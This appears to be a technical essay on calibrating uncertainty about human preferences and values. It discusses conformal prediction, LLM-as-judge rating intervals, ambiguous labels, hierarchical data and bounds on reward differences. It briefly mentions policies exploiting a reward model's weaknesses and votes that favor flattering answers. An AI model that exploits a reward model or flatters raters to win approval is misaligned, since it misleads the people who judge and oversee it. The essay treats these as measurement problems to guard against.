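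Cycles do occur in other kinds of data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures such as accuracy, speed and length as voters on which language model was better, and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Language models' own choices can also be cyclic, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains as a mixture of several orderings, each consistent on its own. A cycle in pooled votes therefore rules out a single reward function for everybody, but each rater may still have their own.

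Repeating a question provides another test of the model. If everyone shares the reward difference of 0.85, about 42 of 100 people should change their answer when they see the pair again. If only 10 do, the shared-reward model is wrong, even though it fits the 70% vote perfectly.

### Do other sciences have the same problem?

Many sciences measure things that nobody observes directly, such as temperature, the mass of a star or a student's ability in mathematics. If researchers can put error bars on those, then being unable to observe a true value may be no special obstacle to doing the same for human values.

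This is right for some targets. The baker never observes average demand either, but the distribution of daily demand determines it, so a large enough sample can estimate it closely. The share of people who prefer A can be estimated the same way, and so can lasting disagreement if raters answer twice. Average utility can't, because two populations with different averages can vote identically.

Calibrating a thermometer also relies on reference points, like melting ice, where the temperature is already known. Human values have some rough equivalents, such as answers that nearly everyone would condemn on reflection. These help catch a bad reward model, but they are easy cases, and a method that gets them right may still fail on contested ones.

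We can also check different kinds of thermometer against each other, and when two disagree, physics helps explain which one is off. In a preference reversal, a person's choice conflicts with their own valuation, and no accepted theory establishes which is mistaken. An analyst who picks one makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Measuring something can also change it. A cold thermometer cools the soup slightly, by an amount physicists can calculate, but if a question helps create the preference it asks about, there may be no earlier preference to recover.

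The closest comparison is with psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues borrow several checks from research on attitudes. A genuine preference should stay stable over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person does and fit with related attitudes. These checks are useful because raters can fail them, just as a model can fail a statistical test. But a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could pass all four, and passing gives no probability that a value set contains what this person would want after reflection.

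## What can be calibrated from human feedback without a true answer?

Developers record votes, ratings and the verdicts of expert panels, and an uncertainty set can be calibrated to any of these. Its confidence level then applies only to the target it was calibrated to. Nobody records what a person would want after full reflection, so there is no held-out data for calibrating a set to that.

### The next judgement

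Ordinary conformal prediction can produce a set of possible judgements for the next rater. If the next rater and question come from the same pool as the held-out ones, the set contains the rater's actual judgement with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over samples and new cases.

When people vote between two answers, the set often has to include both, so ratings on a scale tell us more. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models rate summaries and pieces of reasoning from 1 to 5. They used half of each data set to calibrate intervals that should contain the human rating 90% of the time, and the other half to test them. The table shows results for two of their nine methods with GPT-4o mini as the judge, averaged over 30 random splits.

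| What the judge rated | Quantile method: width | Contains human rating | Histogram method: width | Contains human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of summaries | 1.15 | 94% | 0.67 | 89% |
| Coherence of summaries | 2.87 | 93% | 2.41 | 83% |
| Reasoning, e-SNLI data | 3.04 | 97% | 1.36 | 72% |
| Reasoning, DROP data | 3.82 | 97% | 1.86 | 69% |

The scale is 4 points wide, so an interval of 3.82 points rules out almost nothing. The histogram method gives narrower intervals, but they miss the human rating far too often. Some of the misses are small, such as a rating of 4 when the interval ends at 3.9, and Sheng and colleagues suggest rounding the ends outwards to include those ratings.

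For the summaries, the "human rating" was the average of three raters' scores. An average varies less than a single rating, so an interval calibrated to the average will miss a new individual rating more often. The developer has to choose whether the interval should cover the average or an individual rating before calibrating it.

Developers can calibrate reward models in a similar way. *RewardUQ* (2026) converts bounds on rewards into bounds on the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, which developers can compare with actual votes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) puts a conformal interval around each answer's reward and gives answers with wide intervals less weight in training. Its coverage proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new answer are exchangeable, so developers need human judgements of the new policy's answers to keep the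 guarantee.

Even a perfectly calibrated prediction set doesn't correct the raters' mistakes. If flattery misleads most raters, the set will correctly predict that they choose the flattering answer.

### The spread of judgements

Developers often replace several people's judgements with the majority verdict before they calibrate. If people split 70 to 30 on every question, a set with only the majority's answer always contains the majority verdict but misses 30% of individual judgements.

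Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, keep the disagreement in the calibration data. Their method has three steps:

1. Turn the opinions about each held-out case into a plausibility for every possible label. If 30% of raters chose B, its plausibility is 30%.
2. Draw one or more labels at random for each case, with these plausibilities as the probabilities.
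3. Calibrate on the drawn labels as if they were ordinary ones.

With one drawn label per case, this is ordinary conformal prediction, so the set contains a new label drawn the same way with probability at least 1 − ε. The result depends on which labels were drawn, and it varies less with ten labels per case. But ten labels for one case are not ten independent cases, so the proven guarantee falls to 1 − 2ε, although the coverage Stutz and colleagues measured stayed close to 1 − ε. A variant that splits the data once more guarantees (1 − ε)(1 − α), where α is the chance that a correction estimated on the extra data is wrong.

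The factor of 2 comes from averaging p-values. A label's p-value is the smallest level at which the test would reject it, and each round of drawing produces a new one. The average of several p-values may not be a valid p-value, but twice the average always is. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the full 1 − ε guarantee by using e-values instead. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Averaging several e-values preserves both properties, so by Markov's inequality the average reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε when the hypothesis is true. The set therefore keeps only the labels whose average e-value is below 1/ε. Markov's inequality is often loose, so these sets may be larger than necessary.

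Stutz and colleagues tested their method on 1,949 cases of skin disease with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered likely in each case. A condition scores 1 for each first place, ½ for each second place and so on. Its plausibility is its share of the total score. If one doctor lists eczema and then psoriasis, and another lists only psoriasis, eczema has a plausibility of 40% and psoriasis 60%.

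Sets calibrated to the most plausible condition contained only 62% of the total plausibility, short of the 73% coverage target. Calibrating with ten labels drawn per case raised average coverage to 73% and increased the set size from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The smaller sets sometimes left out conditions that the dermatologists had listed, including melanoma.

The 73% refers to the dermatologists' combined opinion. Confirming a patient's actual condition would often take invasive tests, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee coverage of a truth that nobody observed. The scores of 1 and ½ are also a convention, and different scores would change the target. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) applies the same method to galaxies of ambiguous type, and it also depends on how researchers combine opinions.

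When applied to human values, the guarantee averages over cases and opinions, so a 95% set can always leave out the same 5% of people if they hold a minority view on every question. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) instead calculates conformal scores separately for each person who labelled content for moderation, and uses them to show whose judgements a model differs from.

### People as the sample

A hundred judgements from one person are weak evidence about the next person. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) studies data with several observations of each subject. Observations of the same subject tend to be similar, so the pooled data are not exchangeable with an observation of someone new. The simplest remedy is to draw one observation at random from each subject and rank those. A two-sided interval at ε = 5% then requires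 at least 39 subjects, however many observations there are of each. Repeating the draw many times uses more of the data, but again lowers the proven guarantee to 1 − 2ε.

These intervals predict a single observation of a new person. A 5% miss rate could mean that the intervals miss each person 5% of the time, or that they always miss the same 5% of people. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) distinguishes these cases with a "second-moment" guarantee, which concerns the average square of each person's miss rate. That average is 0.0025 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The method requires independent repeated measurements, and its sets become noticeably wider if the fitted model is poor.

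To cover people's values, an analyst could treat each person as one observation. The following is an illustration with invented numbers, not a tested method:

1. Ask 159 people to compare pairs of answers that differ in accuracy, caution and warmth. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, which gives a value vector of three weights per person.
2. Use 100 of the people to choose a shape, such as an ellipsoid around their average vector.
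3. For each of the other 59, calculate how far the ellipsoid has to grow to reach their vector, and use the largest result as its size.

If the 159 people are a random sample of a population, the ellipsoid contains the fitted vectors of at least 95% of that population, with 95% confidence. The proof is the same as for the order-statistic rule, with people in place of days. If a change to an AI system is an improvement under every vector in the ellipsoid, then it is an improvement for at least 95% of that population, judged by their own fitted values.

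Those fitted values contain measurement error. Suppose the true weight on accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, and 25 comparisons measure one person's weight with a standard error of 0.4. The fitted weights then have a standard deviation of 0.64, so the set is typically about 28% too wide. Adding people doesn't reduce this excess, but asking each person for 100 comparisons instead of 25 reduces it to about 8%.

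The set can also be too small when analysts pull each person's estimate towards the average. They usually do this because someone who picks the more accurate answer all 25 times would otherwise have an infinite fitted weight. In this example, the standard adjustment for bell curves reduces the standard deviation of the estimates to 0.39. A set just wide enough for 95% of the adjusted estimates contains only 87% of the true weights.

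The analyst can allow for the error by giving each held-out person a 99% confidence region and enlarging the ellipsoid until it contains all of these regions. A person's score is then too low with probability at most 1%. To keep 95% confidence, the analyst needs 74 held-out people instead of 59, because each score now falls short of the required size with probability up to 0.96 instead of 0.95. The regions still depend on the Bradley–Terry model correctly describing how each person makes mistakes.

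The guarantee also applies only to the population the analyst sampled. If the recruitment pool excludes 8% of the system's users, and those users have very different values, the set may cover as little as 87% of all users.

A violation level of 5% also means something different here. The bakery's shortages were scattered over the year, but a value set leaves out the same people every day, potentially 3 million in a country with 60 million adults. The set's shape determines who they are. An ellipsoid leaves out those furthest from the average, who might belong to a religious minority or have an unusual medical need. The analyst can lower ε to 1% by sizing the set on 299 people, or can size a separate set for each group on 59 of its members. The analyst can calculate how many people to ask, but deciding how many people a system may disregard, and which ones, is an ethical choice.

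### Bounds that widen with the assumed error

An analyst who can't justify a single model of human error can report how the conclusion changes with the assumed error. Partial identification means reporting every value compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Sensitivity analysis means repeating the calculation with weaker and weaker assumptions.

Suppose 70% of a very large group vote for answer A, but some voters would change their answer after checking the facts. The table shows the share of the group who would then prefer A.

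| Share of votes that are wrong | Errors are random | All errors favour A | Errors of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% | 60% | 60% to 80% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% | 50% to 90% |
| 30% | 100% | 40% | 40% to 100% |

Random errors make the true majority look smaller than it is, while flattery can create a majority that doesn't exist. The kind of error therefore matters as much as the rate. An analyst who knows neither can still report that A keeps its majority as long as fewer than 20% of votes are wrong. With a smaller sample, the analyst also has to widen these bounds to allow for sampling error. Collecting more votes reduces this extra width, but not the widths in the last column.

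These bounds have no α of their own. They hold with certainty if the assumption about errors is true, but they don't give the probability that the assumption is true.

A similar calculation is possible for rewards. Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, construct sets for a hidden parameter that differs from case to case, using only the observed responses. They have to know how the parameter determines the response, and they point out that the task is impossible without some such structure. With Bradley–Terry as the known model, the method works like this:

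1. Build a conformal set of votes that misses the next vote with probability at most γ.
2. For each candidate reward difference, calculate the probability that a vote would fall outside this set.
3. Keep the candidate if that probability is at most γ/ε.

For the true reward difference, the probability in step 2 is at most γ on average. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds γ/ε with probability at most ε. The method therefore wrongly rejects the true value with probability at most ε, and this guarantee doesn't require anyone to observe a true reward.

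When ε = 10% and γ = 2%, and the set of votes contains only A, the method keeps every reward difference of 1.39 or more, which are those for which at least 80% of people would choose A. If the set contains both answers, no vote can fall outside it, so the method keeps every possible reward difference.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply this method to human preferences and prove what happens when the choice model is wrong. Let Δ be the average difference between the true probabilities of the votes and those that the model derives from the true rewards. The probability of missing the true reward difference is then at most

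ε(1 + Δ/γ).

In the example, an error of 2 percentage points raises the bound from 10% to 20%, and an error of 18 points raises it to 100%.

By the same argument, keeping the miss rate at 10% for an assumed Δ requires widening the set by raising the threshold in step 3 to (γ + Δ)/ε. When the conformal set contains only A, an assumed error of 2 points lowers the smallest reward difference in the reward set from 1.39 to 0.41, and an error of 3 points lowers it to zero. With a larger error, the set includes rewards under which B is the better answer. Because Δ depends on the true rewards, the analyst can't determine it from votes alone and has to assume a value or look for evidence elsewhere.

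### Stand-ins for the truth

In a simulation, a researcher writes down a reward function, generates votes from it, builds a set from the votes and checks whether the set contains the original function. Repeating this many times tests both the proof and the code, and can show how badly a method fails when an assumption is false. Suppose 60% of people would prefer A on reflection, but flattery raises A's share of the vote to 70%. The usual 95% Bradley–Terry interval contains the reward difference that matches the 60% in about 45% of samples of 100 votes and in almost no samples of 1,000. The simulation can't show whether flattery affects real people this way.

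Stutz and colleagues also ran a test on simulated data, where the true labels were known. When they calibrated to majority labels, coverage of the true labels was well below the 95% target. Drawing several labels per case brought it back to 95%. But they drew those labels from the true probabilities, so the test supports the calibration step, not the step that turns people's opinions into plausibilities.

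Liu and colleagues trained policies on simulated rankings with known rewards, so they could measure how far each policy was from the best one, which real data wouldn't have shown. The gap narrowed as they added prompts, then levelled off above zero because the sets made the policy too cautious. Adding more prompts without human labels couldn't correct that.

A stronger reward model is a more realistic stand-in for a true answer, and Wang, Liu and Blanchet used one to set the radius of their reward sets. It can show that training exploits weaknesses of the first reward model. But if both models learned from votes that favored flattery, both will overrate flattering answers, and their agreement will make the radius look safer than it is.

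Without a true answer, a set can be calibrated to the verdicts of an expert panel. Suppose a panel checks the facts, hears objections and then judges 59 randomly chosen questions. The order-statistic rule can size a set that contains the panel's verdict on at least 95% of similar questions, with 95% confidence. For this to hold for a new policy, the questions must include that policy's answers. The panel's verdicts can also refute a set built from quick votes. If that set is supposed to have 95% coverage but misses the panel's verdict on 12 of the 59 questions, it clearly doesn't cover 95% of what this panel would decide. Passing the test doesn't show that the panel is right. A second panel could check whether the verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but both panels might share a mistake.

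Asking some of the original voters again can narrow the bounds from the sensitivity analysis. Suppose a random 100 of them check the facts, and 12 change their vote. With 95% confidence, at most about 19% of all voters would change their vote after checking. Support for A would then be between 51% and 89%, so A probably keeps its majority. This method measures the error rate instead of assuming it, but only for errors that checking the facts can correct.

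### Are the sets too wide to guide action?

A set that includes every plausible view may leave a developer with no acceptable action. Some of Sheng and colleagues' intervals covered nearly the whole rating scale, and Liu and colleagues' reward sets become unbounded when both votes remain plausible. Caution can also reduce performance, as in Wang, Liu and Blanchet's experiments, where training for the worst-case reward did worse than the standard algorithms with no protection.

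One reply is that a narrow set can be worse than a wide one. The histogram intervals looked more useful than the wide ones, but they missed up to 31% of the human ratings. When an interval covers the whole scale, the developer learns that the judge can't replace human raters for that task. When the same judge rated the consistency of summaries, its intervals were only 1.15 points wide, narrow enough to separate good summaries from bad ones.

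A wide set can also be enough for some decisions. In the earlier example with two features, adding a correct fact raised the reward under every reward function in the ellipsoid, even though the functions differed on extra length. A developer can also test one proposed change directly, without building a set of values. If 59 randomly chosen people compare the old and new systems and none prefers the old one, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of the population would prefer it. With 124 people, the same conclusion holds if at most two prefer the old system. The result applies only to the change that people compared and the judgement they gave at the time.

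The choice of criterion matters too, since minimizing regret gave the best result in those experiments. But changing the criterion wasn't enough by itself, because a simpler version of the regret method scored only 1.17 points under the stronger reward model, slightly less than either standard algorithm.

When the set doesn't settle a question, the system can ask the user or keep its current behaviour. The training objective of Liu and colleagues has a similar effect. If both votes remain plausible, it favours leaving the relative probabilities of the two answers unchanged. In their main test with a language model, this caution barely changed accuracy. The trained model picked the preferred answer in 66.6% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training. However, the current behaviour may already serve some people badly, so keeping it isn't a neutral choice.

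These replies are weakest when people firmly disagree. If 70% always want answer A and 30% always want B, a set that covers 95% of people must include both answers, and more data will not remove either. The system can sometimes give each person the answer they want by using a set calibrated to that person's own judgements, as Dunn and colleagues do when they predict new observations of a known subject. If the rule must be the same for everyone, someone has to decide how to weigh the two groups.
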